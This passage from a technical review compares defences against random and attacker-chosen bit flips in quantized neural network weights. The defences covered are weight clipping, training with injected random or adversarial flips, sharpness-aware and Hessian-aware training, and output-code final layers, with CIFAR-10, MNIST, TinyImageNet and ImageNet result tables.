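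Results for other settings and architectures show how much the benefit varies. All the networks below have 8-bit weights, face a 1.5% error rate on CIFAR-10 and, where they use injection, were trained at 1%:

| Network and weight limit | Neither method | Clipping only | Clipping and injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, 0.1 | 68.65% | 12.22% | 8.65% |
| SimpleNet, 0.05 | 68.65% | 7.92% | 7.26% |
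| SimpleNet, per-layer limits | 68.65% | 8.14% | 7.02% |
| ResNet-20, 0.1 | 81.25% | 11.23% | 8.96% |
| ResNet-50, 0.1 | 90.98% | 36.39% | 11.27% |

As the second row shows, halving the weight limit lowers robust test error to 7.92%, which is better than adding injection at the original limit. Clean error rises from 4.82% to 5.44%, but halving the limit doesn't require a second pass through the network. Once the limits are well chosen, injection reduces error on SimpleNet by only about one more percentage point.

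The strongest evidence for injecting bit flips during training comes from ResNet-50, which has about 23.5 million weights. With clipping at 0.1 alone, its error under bit flips was still 36.39%. Adding flips during training cut this by 25 points and barely changed clean error. A tighter or per-layer clipping limit might have achieved part of the same gain, but the comparison includes only one limit for this network.

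Injection also helps more when each weight has fewer bits. For a 4-bit SimpleNet with a limit of 0.1, it reduced robust test error by 6 points, from 15.79% to 9.77%, compared with 3.6 points at 8 bits.

These figures are averages over 50 random error patterns, which seems to be enough. When Stutz and colleagues repeated one test with a million patterns, the average changed only from 6.71% to 6.73%. Injection also reduces the variation between patterns. In the first row of the table, the standard deviation fell from 1.29 points with clipping alone to 0.37 with injection.

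In a SimpleNet trained with a weight limit of 0.05 and a 2% bit error rate, test error rose only from 5.42% with no flips to 7.58% with the roughly 880,000 random flips calculated earlier. Stutz and colleagues point to this large number of flips when discussing why random training also helps against a few hundred chosen flips. But random and chosen flips affect the network differently, because random shifts partly cancel when a layer sums its inputs, while an attacker can choose flips whose effects all add up.

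### Why one fixed error pattern is not enough

When a chip runs at low voltage, the same memory cells tend to fail each time. Some engineers have therefore measured the errors of a particular chip and trained the network on that exact pattern. Lowering the voltage adds errors without removing any, so one might expect a network trained for a low voltage to work at least as well at a higher one.

Stutz and colleagues found that a network trained on one fixed pattern of bit errors can do worse when some of those errors are removed. They trained a SimpleNet on a pattern with a bit error rate of 2.5%. Its robust test error was 7.87% on that pattern but rose to 14.14% when they reduced the rate to 1%, even though training had included all the remaining errors.

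The likely explanation is that a bit that is wrong at every step acts as a constant, so training adjusts the other weights around the wrong value and the network comes to rely on it. SimpleNet has about 44 million weight bits, so lowering the bit error rate from 2.5% to 1% restores about 660,000 of them to their stored values. These corrections disturb a network that has adapted to the errors.

Clipping reduced the effect. With $w_{\max} = 0.15$, the network's error on the trained pattern was 8.50% at a bit error rate of 1% and 7.41% at 2.5%. On new random patterns, its error was 12.09% at 1% and 61.59% at 2.5%. A network trained with the same limit but no injected flips had errors of 13.08% and 61.20% on such patterns. Training on the fixed pattern therefore added almost no protection against new patterns beyond what clipping gave.

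Bit errors measured on real chips produced even larger failures. Stutz and colleagues trained an unclipped network on one chip's persistent bit errors at a rate of 0.63%, and its test error at that rate was 10.76%. Raising the voltage reduces bit errors, but at a rate of 0.1% on the same chip, the network's test error was 85.84%, close to guessing.

Drawing new flips at each step avoids the problem, because no wrong value lasts long enough for the network to rely on it. In every row of the earlier table, test error rises steadily with the number of flips.

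### Tests on errors from real chips

The random flips in training are independent and equally likely to hit any bit, which real memory errors may not be. Stutz and colleagues therefore tested their networks on error maps from three chips. They placed the weights in the mapped memory at several starting positions and averaged the results. The networks in this table have a limit of 0.05, and those with injection were trained at 1.5%:

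| Chip | Bit error rate | Neither method | Clipping only | Clipping and injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86% | 23.57% | 7.17% | 7.04% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 89.84% | 10.50% | 9.37% |
| 2 | 0.14% | 6.00% | 5.98% | 6.00% |
| 2 | 1% | 74.00% | 10.02% | 9.00% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 5.47% | 5.78% | 5.85% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 80.49% | 11.88% | 12.44% |

Protection carries over to all three chips, but nearly all of it comes from clipping. Adding injection lowers error by about one percentage point at the higher rates on chips 1 and 2, and raises it slightly on chip 3. Per-layer limits further reduce the error of clipping and injection combined, to 7.58% on chip 1 and 7.34% on chip 2 at the higher rates.

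Chip 1 has roughly random errors, like those in training. On chips 2 and 3, the errors line up along columns of the memory, which does more damage at the same error rate. With independent flips at a rate of 0.5%, the network trained with injected errors had a test error of 6.50%, about half its error on chip 3.

Columns matter because of how the memory is laid out. Each row in the maps of chips 2 and 3 holds 128 bits, or sixteen 8-bit weights, so all the bits in one column have the same position within their weights. A faulty column can therefore hit the top bits of thousands of weights. On chip 2, about four fifths of the errors at the 1% rate also changed a 0 to a 1, so most top-bit errors shifted their weights in the same direction and could not cancel. Stutz and colleagues suggest that developers with detailed measurements could build such patterns into the training errors, but warn that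 the network might then overfit to a few chips.

### The cost, and harder tasks

The second pass roughly doubles the computation in each training step, but training took about three times as long as with clipping alone because the bit-flipping code was unoptimized. The trained network runs at normal speed.

How much injection raises clean error depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, it changed clean error by less than one percentage point in most settings. On TinyImageNet, Stutz and colleagues report a clean error of 36.77% for a ResNet-18 without either method, 37.42% with clipping, and 42.30% with clipping and injection at 1%. Most of the increase comes from injection, which adds about 49 mistakes per 1,000 images. Injection's advantage over clipping alone under random bit errors was also smaller on TinyImageNet, especially when all layers shared a single weight limit. Stutz and colleagues take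 this as a sign that training with bit errors is harder on this dataset. The high loss threshold may have contributed by letting the flips start too early, which a run with a lower threshold would test.

Networks also tolerate a lower error rate when the task is harder. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, injection kept robust test error at 0.9% with 2-bit weights and an error rate of 12.5%, while clipping alone gave 90%, the same as guessing. On CIFAR-100, an error rate of 0.1% raised test error by more than three points even with both clipping and injection. Without protection, an error rate of 0.001% (roughly 900 flips in a network the size of ResNet-18) added more than seven points to test error on TinyImageNet.

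Hardening the weights also leaves other data in memory exposed to flips, such as the layer outputs that a network stores briefly. The test error of a SimpleNet trained with per-layer limits and flips only in its weights rose to 19.83% when 0.5% of the bits in its stored layer outputs were wrong. Injecting flips into weights, inputs and layer outputs together during training reduced this to 13.51%, but nearly doubled the error without flips, from 4.62% to 9.16%.

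## Training against worst-case bit errors

At each training step, adversarial bit error training searches for a small set of bit flips that raises the loss as much as possible, rather than choosing flips at random. The network learns to answer correctly despite these flips. When Stutz and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, it gave the lowest error at some limits on the number of flips, but random bit error training did about as well at others.

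### Finding harmful flips quickly

The objective puts one optimization inside another:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\hat{B}\,:\,D(\hat{B},B)\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\hat{B}),\,y\big)\Big] .$$

$B$ stands for the bits that store the weights $w$, $\hat{B}$ for the bits after the attack and $D$ for the number of flips, as in the attacker's problem under a flip budget. The attack may flip at most $\epsilon$ bits in total and at most one per weight. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the weights against its result. The formula leaves out the loss of the intact network, which random bit error training includes.

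Training has to solve the inner problem again for every batch, so the attack must be fast. BFA took one to two seconds per iteration in these tests, and a larger budget needs more iterations. Stutz and colleagues instead choose all the flips together, using gradient ascent and a projection that brings the result back within the limits:

1. Flip a random number of bits, from zero up to $\epsilon$, and make a floating-point copy of the resulting weights.
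2. Run the batch through the damaged network and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Divide each layer's gradient by its largest absolute entry, and move the floating-point copy in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Quantize the copy and compare it with the original weights. Keep the changes in the $\epsilon$ weights that moved furthest, and undo the rest.
5. In each weight that is still different, keep only the most significant changed bit.
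6. Use the result as the new damaged network and return to step 2.

Suppose a weight stored as 3, or 00000011, has moved to the bottom of the range, −127, or 10000001. These values differ in two bits, and step 5 changes only the higher one, giving 10000011, or −125. If the weight has instead moved to the top of the range, 127, the highest bit that differs is worth 64, so the weight becomes 67. The attack can therefore lower this weight by 128 steps but raise it by only 64.

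The floating-point copy keeps the movement of every weight, including those whose changes step 4 undid. A weight that was narrowly left out in one round can therefore replace a selected weight in a later round, whereas BFA never reverses a flip.

During training, the attack runs for 10 rounds with a learning rate of 0.5. After the scaling in step 3, the weight with the largest gradient in each layer moves by 0.5 in one round. If the clipping limit is 0.05, that move takes the weight past the far end of the range from any starting point, so the attack can make large changes from the first round. After the last round, the training program computes the gradient for the damaged network and uses it to update the intact weights.

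Each round takes 0.15 to 0.2 seconds, whatever the budget. At that speed, 10 rounds in each of the roughly 98,000 training steps on CIFAR-10 would take about two days. BFA makes five flips per iteration in these tests, so it would need 32 iterations to reach 160 flips, and the same training would take five to ten weeks.

### Keeping the training stable

The loss of the attacked network can be 10 to 100 times that of the intact one, so a single batch could disrupt training. Stutz and colleagues therefore clip every entry of the gradient to between −0.05 and 0.05. At their initial learning rate of 0.05, one batch can change a weight by at most 0.0025, ignoring momentum, which is 5% of a weight-clipping limit of 0.05.

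The attack also starts only after the network has learned something, as judged by the same loss thresholds used for random flips. Training on CIFAR-10 uses 160 flips, even though testing uses up to 640, because training with more flips was too hard and did not improve robustness.

Even with these precautions, training is very sensitive to the attack's learning rate, gradient scaling and momentum. A poor choice can stop the network from converging, in which case the clean loss stalls or climbs once the attack begins. It can also produce a network that converges normally but gains little protection, which is harder to notice.

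Such a hidden failure can occur when an attack gets stuck. With 320 flips, an untargeted attack on all layers raised the error of an unprotected CIFAR-10 network only from 4.89% to 8.54%. A targeted attack with the same number of flips raised it to 91.18%. The untargeted attack had missed the harmful flips, so its result could be mistaken for robustness.

Training against an attack that misses harmful flips would do little to protect the network. Stutz and colleagues found that their untargeted attack needed both gradient scaling and momentum to succeed. The version they use in training, however, has no momentum and runs for 10 rounds instead of 100, so it probably finds less harmful flips than the attack they use for testing. Before a long training run, a developer can try the training attack on an unprotected network. If it barely raises the loss, the attack needs tuning first.

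### Does training on chosen flips work?

He and colleagues concluded in 2020 that training on chosen flips was not a promising defence, as Stutz and colleagues report. Their reply was that a faster attack makes the method work. To test this, they ran their attack 80 times on each network with different starting points and settings, including targeted attacks and attacks confined to the first or last layer. Each attack searched for harmful flips using 100 held-out images, and they measured the damage on 9,000 others. The table gives the worst error on CIFAR-10 over all 80 attempts:

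| Training method | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping or injection | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Clipping at 0.05 | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| Clipping and random flips (2%) | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Clipping and chosen flips (160) | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

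At 320 flips, training on chosen flips is clearly better, with an error of 26.22% against 33.86% for training on random flips and 60.76% for clipping alone. At 160 and 480 flips, training on random flips gives the lower error, but by less than one percentage point, which is too little to rank the two methods without repeated training runs.

Measured in flips, the gain over clipping is modest. An attacker needs about 520 flips (interpolated between the columns) to do as much damage to either of the last two networks as 320 flips do to the clipped one, or about 1.6 times as many. The gain over no protection is more than fourfold, since the unprotected network was already at chance level with 160 flips, while the network trained on chosen flips still classified more than a fifth of the images correctly after 640.

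Breaking down the results at 320 flips by type of attack shows where training helped:

| Training method | Untargeted, all layers | Targeted, all layers | Last layer only | First layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping or injection | 8.54% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 89.06% |
| Clipping at 0.05 | 24.04% | 35.20% | 35.86% | 60.76% |
| Clipping and chosen flips (160) | 10.01% | 20.20% | 26.22% | 12.33% |

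Training on chosen flips cut the clipped network's error from 60.76% to 12.33% when flips hit the first layer, which had been its weakest. Error from flips in the last layer fell much less, from 35.86% to 26.22%, which left that layer the weakest. A developer who wants more protection might begin there.

These tests may favour adversarial bit error training, because the same kind of attack is used in both training and testing. BFA is a more independent check. With 320 flips, it raised the error of the clipped network to 24.96% and that of the network trained on chosen flips to 15.53%. With 640 flips, the errors were 49.56% and 25.91%. The improvement therefore extends beyond the attack used in training, although BFA does much less damage than the newer attack with the same number of flips.

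Random bit error training also holds up well against BFA. BFA needed an average of 2,253 flips to push the error of a CIFAR-10 network trained this way above 90%, which is 3.5 to 7 times the 320 to 640 flips needed for an unprotected network. But the newer attack raised the error of a network trained this way to 80.36% with only 640 flips, so 2,253 greatly overstates how many flips a capable attacker would need.

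Stutz and colleagues compare the 2,253 flips with the 541 that He and colleagues reported for a binary ResNet-20. The comparison is weak evidence of which training method is better, because the two networks also differ in architecture and normalization, and this version of BFA made five flips at a time.

### Easier and harder datasets

The value of choosing the flips depends strongly on the dataset. On MNIST, where the network has about one million weights, the gap between random and chosen flips is wide:

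| Training method on MNIST | No flips | 80 flips | 160 flips | 240 flips | 320 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 0.05 | 0.38% | 85.09% | 88.81% | 90.11% | 90.26% |
| Clipping and random flips (20%) | 0.39% | 10.13% | 69.90% | 81.16% | 81.94% |
| Clipping and chosen flips (240) | 0.31% | 11.58% | 28.34% | 41.66% | 71.16% |
| The same, with a targeted attack | 0.36% | 10.10% | 19.44% | 31.23% | 51.01% |

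Clipping alone is almost useless here, and training with random flips fails between 80 and 160 worst-case flips, even though it flips a fifth of all bits at each step. The last row shows training against an attack designed to make the network give every image the same randomly chosen label. Attacking every possible label at each step would take too much computation, but attacking one at random was enough to lower the error at 240 flips from 41.66% to 31.23%. This training did not increase clean error compared with clipping.

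Stutz and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 shows less improvement because training with large budgets is harder there and because clipping already works well, which leaves less to gain. They also suspect that differences in architecture affect how much clipping helps.

TinyImageNet is harder still, and no method protects the network for long:

| Training method on TinyImageNet | No flips | 80 flips | 160 flips | 240 flips | 320 flips |
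|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 0.1 | 37.42% | 54.47% | 82.94% | 96.37% | 99.47% |
| Clipping and random flips (1%) | 42.30% | 58.11% | 76.74% | 99.94% | 99.51% |
| Clipping and chosen flips (160) | 37.83% | 52.91% | 61.06% | 97.73% | 99.58% |

At 160 flips, training on chosen flips gives an error 22 points lower than clipping and 16 points lower than training on random flips. At 240 flips, all three networks perform close to chance. Training on chosen flips raises clean error by 0.4 points over clipping, compared with 4.9 for training on random flips. The increase is probably smaller because 160 flips disturb the network far less than the roughly 935,000 random flips that a 1% rate produces in a ResNet-18.

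In the second row, the error is slightly lower at 320 flips than at 240. The true worst-case error cannot fall when the attacker may flip more bits, so the search must have missed the most harmful set of flips at 320. Even 80 attempts therefore give only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

These budgets start at 80 or 160 flips, which is large compared with what attackers have achieved on real hardware, such as the eight flips GPUHammer produced. The experiments therefore do not show whether the methods differ at smaller budgets. This matters on TinyImageNet, where 80 chosen flips already add about 15 points to the best network's error.

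On balance, the results contradict He and colleagues' conclusion, since training on chosen flips reduced the damage from two different attacks. But there is little reason to use it on a network like the CIFAR-10 one, where random flips gave similar protection and can be generated without an inner attack or the tuning it requires. There is more reason to use it on MNIST and TinyImageNet, where training on random flips either failed at lower budgets or reduced accuracy much more.

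### Why random flips help against chosen ones

Stutz and colleagues call the success of random training counter-intuitive, because image classifiers trained on random noise usually remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are images with small, carefully chosen changes. They argue that random training works because it flips far more bits than the attacker can.

A simplified calculation shows when the larger number makes up for the partial cancelling of random shifts. Suppose that flipping the top bit of weight $i$ shifts one of the network's outputs by $a_i$, and that the shifts add up. Random flips at rate $p$ then move the output by a typical amount of $\sigma \approx \sqrt{p\sum_i a_i^2}$. An attacker who flips a set $S$ of $\epsilon$ top bits can move it by at most

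$$\sum_{i\in S}|a_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{\epsilon \sum_i a_i^2} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{p}}\;\sigma .$$

Training that makes $\sigma$ smaller therefore also lowers the limit on what the attacker can do. How close the attacker can get to that limit depends on how the network spreads its reliance over the weights:

| Weights that affect the output | Shift from 320 chosen flips | Typical shift from random flips at 2% | Ratio |
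|---|---|---|---|
| All 5.5 million, equally | 320a | 332a | About 1 |
| Only 320, equally | 320a | 2.5a | 126 |

If all the weights matter equally, training with random flips exposes the network to shifts as large as those from 320 chosen flips. If only 320 weights matter, random flips rarely hit more than a few of them at once, so training almost never produces anything like the attack. Ordinary networks seem closer to the second case. *SANAI* (2026), a paper on error correction for weights, scored every weight of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by the damage an attack could do through it and found that the damage was concentrated in the top 1% of weights.

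Training with random bit flips protects against flips chosen by an attacker to the extent that it spreads the network's reliance over many weights. Clipping the weights has the same effect, which may explain why the two methods work well together. There is less room to use random noise this way against adversarial changes to images, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers and noise much larger than the attacker's changes would soon hide the picture.

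### Small changes to every weight

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also trains against a worst case, but it considers small changes to all the weights instead of large changes to a few. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, developed it to make networks more accurate on new data. Its objective is

$$\min_w \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} \mathcal{L}(w+\delta), \qquad \hat\delta = \rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)\|_2} .$$

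The vector $\delta$ contains a change for every weight, and its length may not exceed $\rho$, so the changed weights stay inside a small ball around the original ones. SAM approximates the worst point in the ball by taking one gradient step of length $\rho$. It then computes a second gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights, so each update needs two backward passes. This favours flat regions, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Foret and colleagues recommend $\rho = 0.05$ as a default.

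A flat region sounds like protection against bit flips, but the changes involved are very different. In a layer with a step size of 0.01, a top-bit flip changes one weight by 1.28, about 26 times the radius of the ball. SAM, meanwhile, spreads its change over the whole network. With the 11.7 million weights of a ResNet-18, the root-mean-square change per weight is

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{11.7\ \text{million}}} \approx 0.000015 ,$$

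or about one seven-hundredth of a quantization step. A loss that stays flat over such distances can still rise steeply when one weight jumps by 128 steps.

Clipping the weights at 0.05 reduces the change from a top-bit flip to about 0.05, which puts it at the edge of SAM's ball. SAM's gradient step would still be unlikely to produce this change, because it moves many weights at once. The attack of Stutz and colleagues also starts with a gradient step, but its projection keeps only a few weight changes and allows each to be large.

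SAM does help when every weight changes only slightly. Na, Mehta and Strubell (*Train Flat, Then Compress*, 2022) found that BERT language models fine-tuned with SAM kept more accuracy after compression, which included rounding the weights to 8 bits. Rounding normally moves a weight by at most half a quantization step, whereas flipping its top bit moves it by 128 steps.

Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, tested SAM directly against bit flips. They trained a small MNIST network with 21,840 weights stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and counted the weights in which a single flip could reduce accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. They compared SAM with AdaHessian, an optimizer that uses second derivatives, with HERO, a method for resisting small bounded changes, and with their own Hessian-aware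 training. The curvature column gives a separate measurement of how sharply the loss bends around the trained weights, averaged over five networks:

| Training method | Accuracy | Curvature | Weights that one flip can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.73% | 124 | 10,544 |
| AdaHessian | 98.88% | 127 | 10,473 |
| SAM | 97.15% | 134 | 10,621 |
| HERO | 98.27% | – | 10,274 |
| Hessian-aware | 98.66% | 87 | 8,482 |

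SAM left a slightly larger number of vulnerable weights than ordinary training did. But this is a weak test of whether flatness protects a network, because SAM did not make the network flatter by the paper's measure and also reduced its accuracy. The only method that clearly reduced the average curvature also reduced the number of vulnerable weights by about a fifth. Even that link is tentative, because the measurements vary widely, with standard deviations between 39 and 75.

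Hessian-aware training adds a curvature penalty to the loss. To estimate the curvature, the program picks a random vector $v$ with entries of +1 or −1 and computes $v^{\top}Hv$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It applies the penalty only when the curvature exceeds a level recorded earlier in training, because penalizing it at every step made training unstable. Pranto and colleagues report that attackers then need two to three times as many flips to reach the same goal, with no loss of accuracy. However, 39% of the weights in the MNIST network still had at least one bit that would cause damage if flipped.

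Flipping the highest exponent bit of a floating-point weight can turn 0.002 into about $6.8 \times 10^{35}$, a jump too large for any realistic flattening of the loss landscape to cover. Quantization limits the jump, so flatness might help quantized networks more. *FlatENN* (2023) studies how hardware faults, rather than flips chosen by an attacker, affect quantized networks with many activations at zero. Under bit flips and stuck bits, these networks were up to 11.13% less accurate than standard quantized ones, and the paper identifies sharper minima as a major cause. It proposes sharpness-aware quantization, which applies SAM's objective to quantized networks, as *Sharpness-aware Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) does.

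Other variants of SAM change the size or shape of the perturbation ball. *SAMSON* (Mordido, Henwood and colleagues, 2022), designed for noisy hardware, scales the perturbation according to outlier weights. This also makes sense for bit flips, because the largest weight in a layer determines how much a flip in the top bit changes a weight. *FAT-RABBIT*, a training method for resisting bit-flip attacks, adds a version called M-SAM to handle the large changes that flips cause, and reports better robustness without extra hardware.

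Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, is closely related to SAM. It perturbs the weights while a second attack alters the input images, and it limits the change in each layer relative to the size of that layer's weights. The method still spreads a continuous change over many weights instead of moving one weight by 128 steps, as a bit flip can. It is designed to resist altered images, so success at that task is not evidence of protection against bit flips.

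## Fine-tuning a network that is already trained

Developers often can't retrain a finished network from scratch with clipping or injected flips. They can still fine-tune it to reduce the influence of the most dangerous bits, or to replace the output layer with one that is harder to attack unnoticed. Replacing the output layer has produced the larger measured gains. On ResNet-50, a targeted attack then needed up to 19 times as many flips on average, but the change took 60 more passes through ImageNet.

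Another option is to fine-tune with the piecewise clustering penalty. When Özdenizci and Legenstein tried this, it gave better clean accuracy than training with the penalty from the start, but no additional robustness.

### Estimating the damage from each flip

To reduce the influence of dangerous bits, the developer first has to find them. Trying every flip takes too long. Pranto and colleagues estimate that it would take 503 days for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. As in BFA, gradients give a rough estimate for every bit at once. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss for one weight and $\delta$ is the change that a flip makes to that weight, the loss rises by about

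$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g\,\delta .$$

Here are three 8-bit weights from a layer with a step size of 0.01, with invented gradients:

| Stored integer | Gradient | Most harmful flip | Change in weight | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | Top bit | −1.28 | 0.64 |
| 40 | +0.8 | Second-highest bit | +0.64 | 0.51 |
| −20 | +0.1 | Top bit | +1.28 | 0.13 |

The weight stored as 40 has the steepest gradient, but flipping its top bit would lower the weight and, by this estimate, the loss. The most dangerous bit is therefore in the weight stored as 3.

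For floating-point weights, *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) looks at the sign of the weight multiplied by its gradient. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 enormously increases a weight's magnitude without changing its sign, so the loss should rise if the product is positive. Changing it from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight almost to zero, so the loss should rise if the product is negative.

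The estimate is least reliable in a well-trained network, because training brings the average gradient close to zero. Adding the curvature $h$ of the loss gives $g\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$. For a weight with a gradient of zero and a curvature of 0.5, a change of 1.28 would raise the loss by about 0.41, while the simple estimate gives zero. A developer should therefore use gradients only to make a shortlist, then flip each bit on it and measure the loss. The original data isn't always needed for this, since *BDFA* (2021) runs BFA's search without it, using an idea from data-free quantization.

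The shortlist should also include biases and normalization weights stored in wider formats. When Abumandour and colleagues flipped single random bits in a ResNet-18, the median accuracy loss was 75 percentage points for flips in these wider parameters and zero for flips in the quantized weights.

### Why new weak bits appear

Retraining the most sensitive parts of a network works as a loop:

1. Quantize the network, rank its bits by estimated damage, and check the highest-ranked ones with trial flips.
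2. Fine-tune at a low learning rate, either with some of those bits flipped or with a penalty on the damage they could do. Keep the loss of the intact network in the objective.
3. Quantize again, because the weights and perhaps the step sizes have changed.
4. Rank the bits again. Stop when the worst remaining flip does acceptable damage or clean accuracy has fallen too far.

A single round rarely achieves much, because an attacker can flip the next most harmful bit instead. In the example above, making the first bit harmless reduces the worst estimate only from 0.64 to 0.51.

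Fine-tuning also creates new weak bits. The network still has to recognize the same images, so if it relies less on one weight, it has to rely more on others. The quantization step size may also grow, because it depends on the layer's largest weight. If that weight rises from 1.27 to 1.50, every top-bit flip in the layer shifts a weight by 18% more. Clipping the weights at their old maximum prevents this increase.

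Earlier flips change the ranking too. *Aegis* (2023) flips high-ranking bits to prepare a defence, and recalculates all the gradients after each round because the old ones are no longer accurate for the damaged network. It then leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only extra classifiers inside the network to cope with the damage. This preserves the ranking of the original bits, but an attacker could target the extra classifiers' own weights.

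*FAT-RABBIT*, a fault-aware training method from 2024, tries to leave few weights with a strong influence on the output. A simple loss with the same aim would be

$$\mathcal{L} + \mu\sum_i (g_i\delta_i)^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring makes concentrated damage expensive. One weight with an estimate of 0.6 adds $0.36\mu$, while six weights with estimates of 0.1 add only $0.06\mu$ together. But the penalty uses the same first-order estimate, which is unreliable for the large changes that M-SAM is meant to handle.

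Fault-aware training can also work without a ranking. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) trains networks to withstand several bit flips of the kind radiation causes. This suits accidental errors, but an attacker would choose which bits to flip based on the damage they would do.

Pranto and colleagues' Hessian-aware training, which penalizes sharp curvature in the loss, takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned only the last layer, and report that restricting the curvature calculation to the last layers reduced the computation to 1.18 times that of ordinary training. After this fine-tuning, BFA needed 31 flips instead of 13 to reduce ResNet-18 to chance-level accuracy, and 29 instead of 11 for ResNet-50.

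These gains are plausible but uncertain. The counts for the unhardened networks match the medians that Rakin and colleagues published in 2019. Pranto and colleagues give one count for each hardened network, with no measure of spread, although BFA's counts can vary almost fourfold between runs on the same network.

Hardening also left many dangerous bits in the floating-point ResNet-50. Pranto and colleagues tested about 13.8 million of its weights by flipping the highest exponent bit of each. Before hardening, 5.28 million of these flips cut accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. Afterwards, 4.46 million still did, and clean accuracy had fallen from 76.13% to 75.09%. The method works better against the most damaging flips. *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* (2026), the journal version, reports 20–50% fewer bits that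 destroy 90–100% of a network's accuracy when flipped individually.

Fine-tuning can also make an attacker's list of target bits out of date. Abumandour and colleagues' attack needs no such list because it can use a flip anywhere in the small high-precision arrays. They fine-tuned six convolutional networks for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) while the attack flipped up to four bits per epoch. Four networks fell to chance-level accuracy in every run, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 fell from over 94% to averages of 16.4% and 24.6%.

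### Replacing the class outputs with codes

Output code matching changes what the final layer predicts. An ordinary classifier learns a one-hot target, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. Özdenizci and Legenstein instead give each class $y$ a code $S_y$, which is a string of $N$ values of +1 or −1. The new final layer has $N$ outputs, and a tanh function keeps each output between −1 and 1. Training minimizes the L1 loss, the sum of absolute differences between the outputs and the correct code:

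$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OCM}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\big|f_j(x)-S_{y,j}\big| .$$

To classify an input, the network multiplies its outputs by each class's code, position by position, and sums the products. It chooses the class with the highest sum, whose code correlates best with the outputs.

The codes come from a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Sylvester's method builds one by repeated doubling:

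$$H_1 = (1), \qquad H_{2n} = \begin{pmatrix} H_n & H_n \\ H_n & -H_n \end{pmatrix}.$$

For four classes, the codes could be:

| Class | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Dog | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Hen | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fox | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If each output has the correct sign and a size of 0.9, a picture of a dog gives the outputs 0.9, −0.9, 0.9 and −0.9. The score for "dog" is then 3.6 and the other three scores are 0. If an attacker changes only output 2 to 0.9, "cat", "dog" and "hen" tie at 1.8, so the attacker also has to change output 4 to get "cat".

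The same weights also process pictures of other animals. If the attack pushes outputs 2 and 4 up to 0.9 for every input, the scores become:

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Hen | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hen | 1.8 | −1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fox | 1.8 | −1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The network now labels dogs as cats, but it also misclassifies hens and foxes. To reduce this side effect, a careful attacker would look for weights that respond mainly to dogs.

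Longer codes force the attacker to change more outputs. If each change fully reverses an output, the target class overtakes the correct one only after more than $N/4$ reversals, or at least 5 for a 16-position code and 17 for a 64-position code. The number of bit flips needed may grow more slowly, because one flip in an earlier layer can affect many outputs.

To convert a trained ResNet-50, Özdenizci and Legenstein replaced its final layer with a randomly initialized one and fine-tuned the network for 60 epochs, compared with 100 for the original training. A 1,024-position code makes the final layer only slightly larger than the usual one with 1,000 class outputs, while a 2,048-position code makes it about twice as large.

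### Results with output codes

The main test uses the stealthy version of T-BFA. The table shows the ImageNet results for ResNet-50, averaged over 500 attacks. Success is the share of unseen images from the attacked class that the network labels as the attacker wants.

| Bits and defence | Clean accuracy | Flips | Success | Accuracy on other classes after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, none | 75.92% | 7.69 | 94.74% | 68.64% |
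| 8-bit, clustering (λ = 0.0001) | 74.64% | 26.24 | 91.29% | 57.64% |
| 8-bit, clustering (λ = 0.0005) | 68.73% | 48.65 | 89.32% | 54.81% |
| 8-bit, 1,024-position code | 72.71% | 121.26 | 91.35% | 50.93% |
| 8-bit, 2,048-position code | 73.25% | 145.05 | 92.37% | 50.63% |
| 4-bit, none | 72.56% | 8.97 | 91.81% | 70.50% |
| 4-bit, clustering (λ = 0.0001) | 70.26% | 14.88 | 92.57% | 65.87% |
| 4-bit, clustering (λ = 0.0005) | 65.36% | 28.60 | 90.49% | 59.14% |
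| 4-bit, 1,024-position code | 70.98% | 143.82 | 89.68% | 59.87% |
| 4-bit, 2,048-position code | 71.02% | 122.06 | 90.20% | 59.86% |

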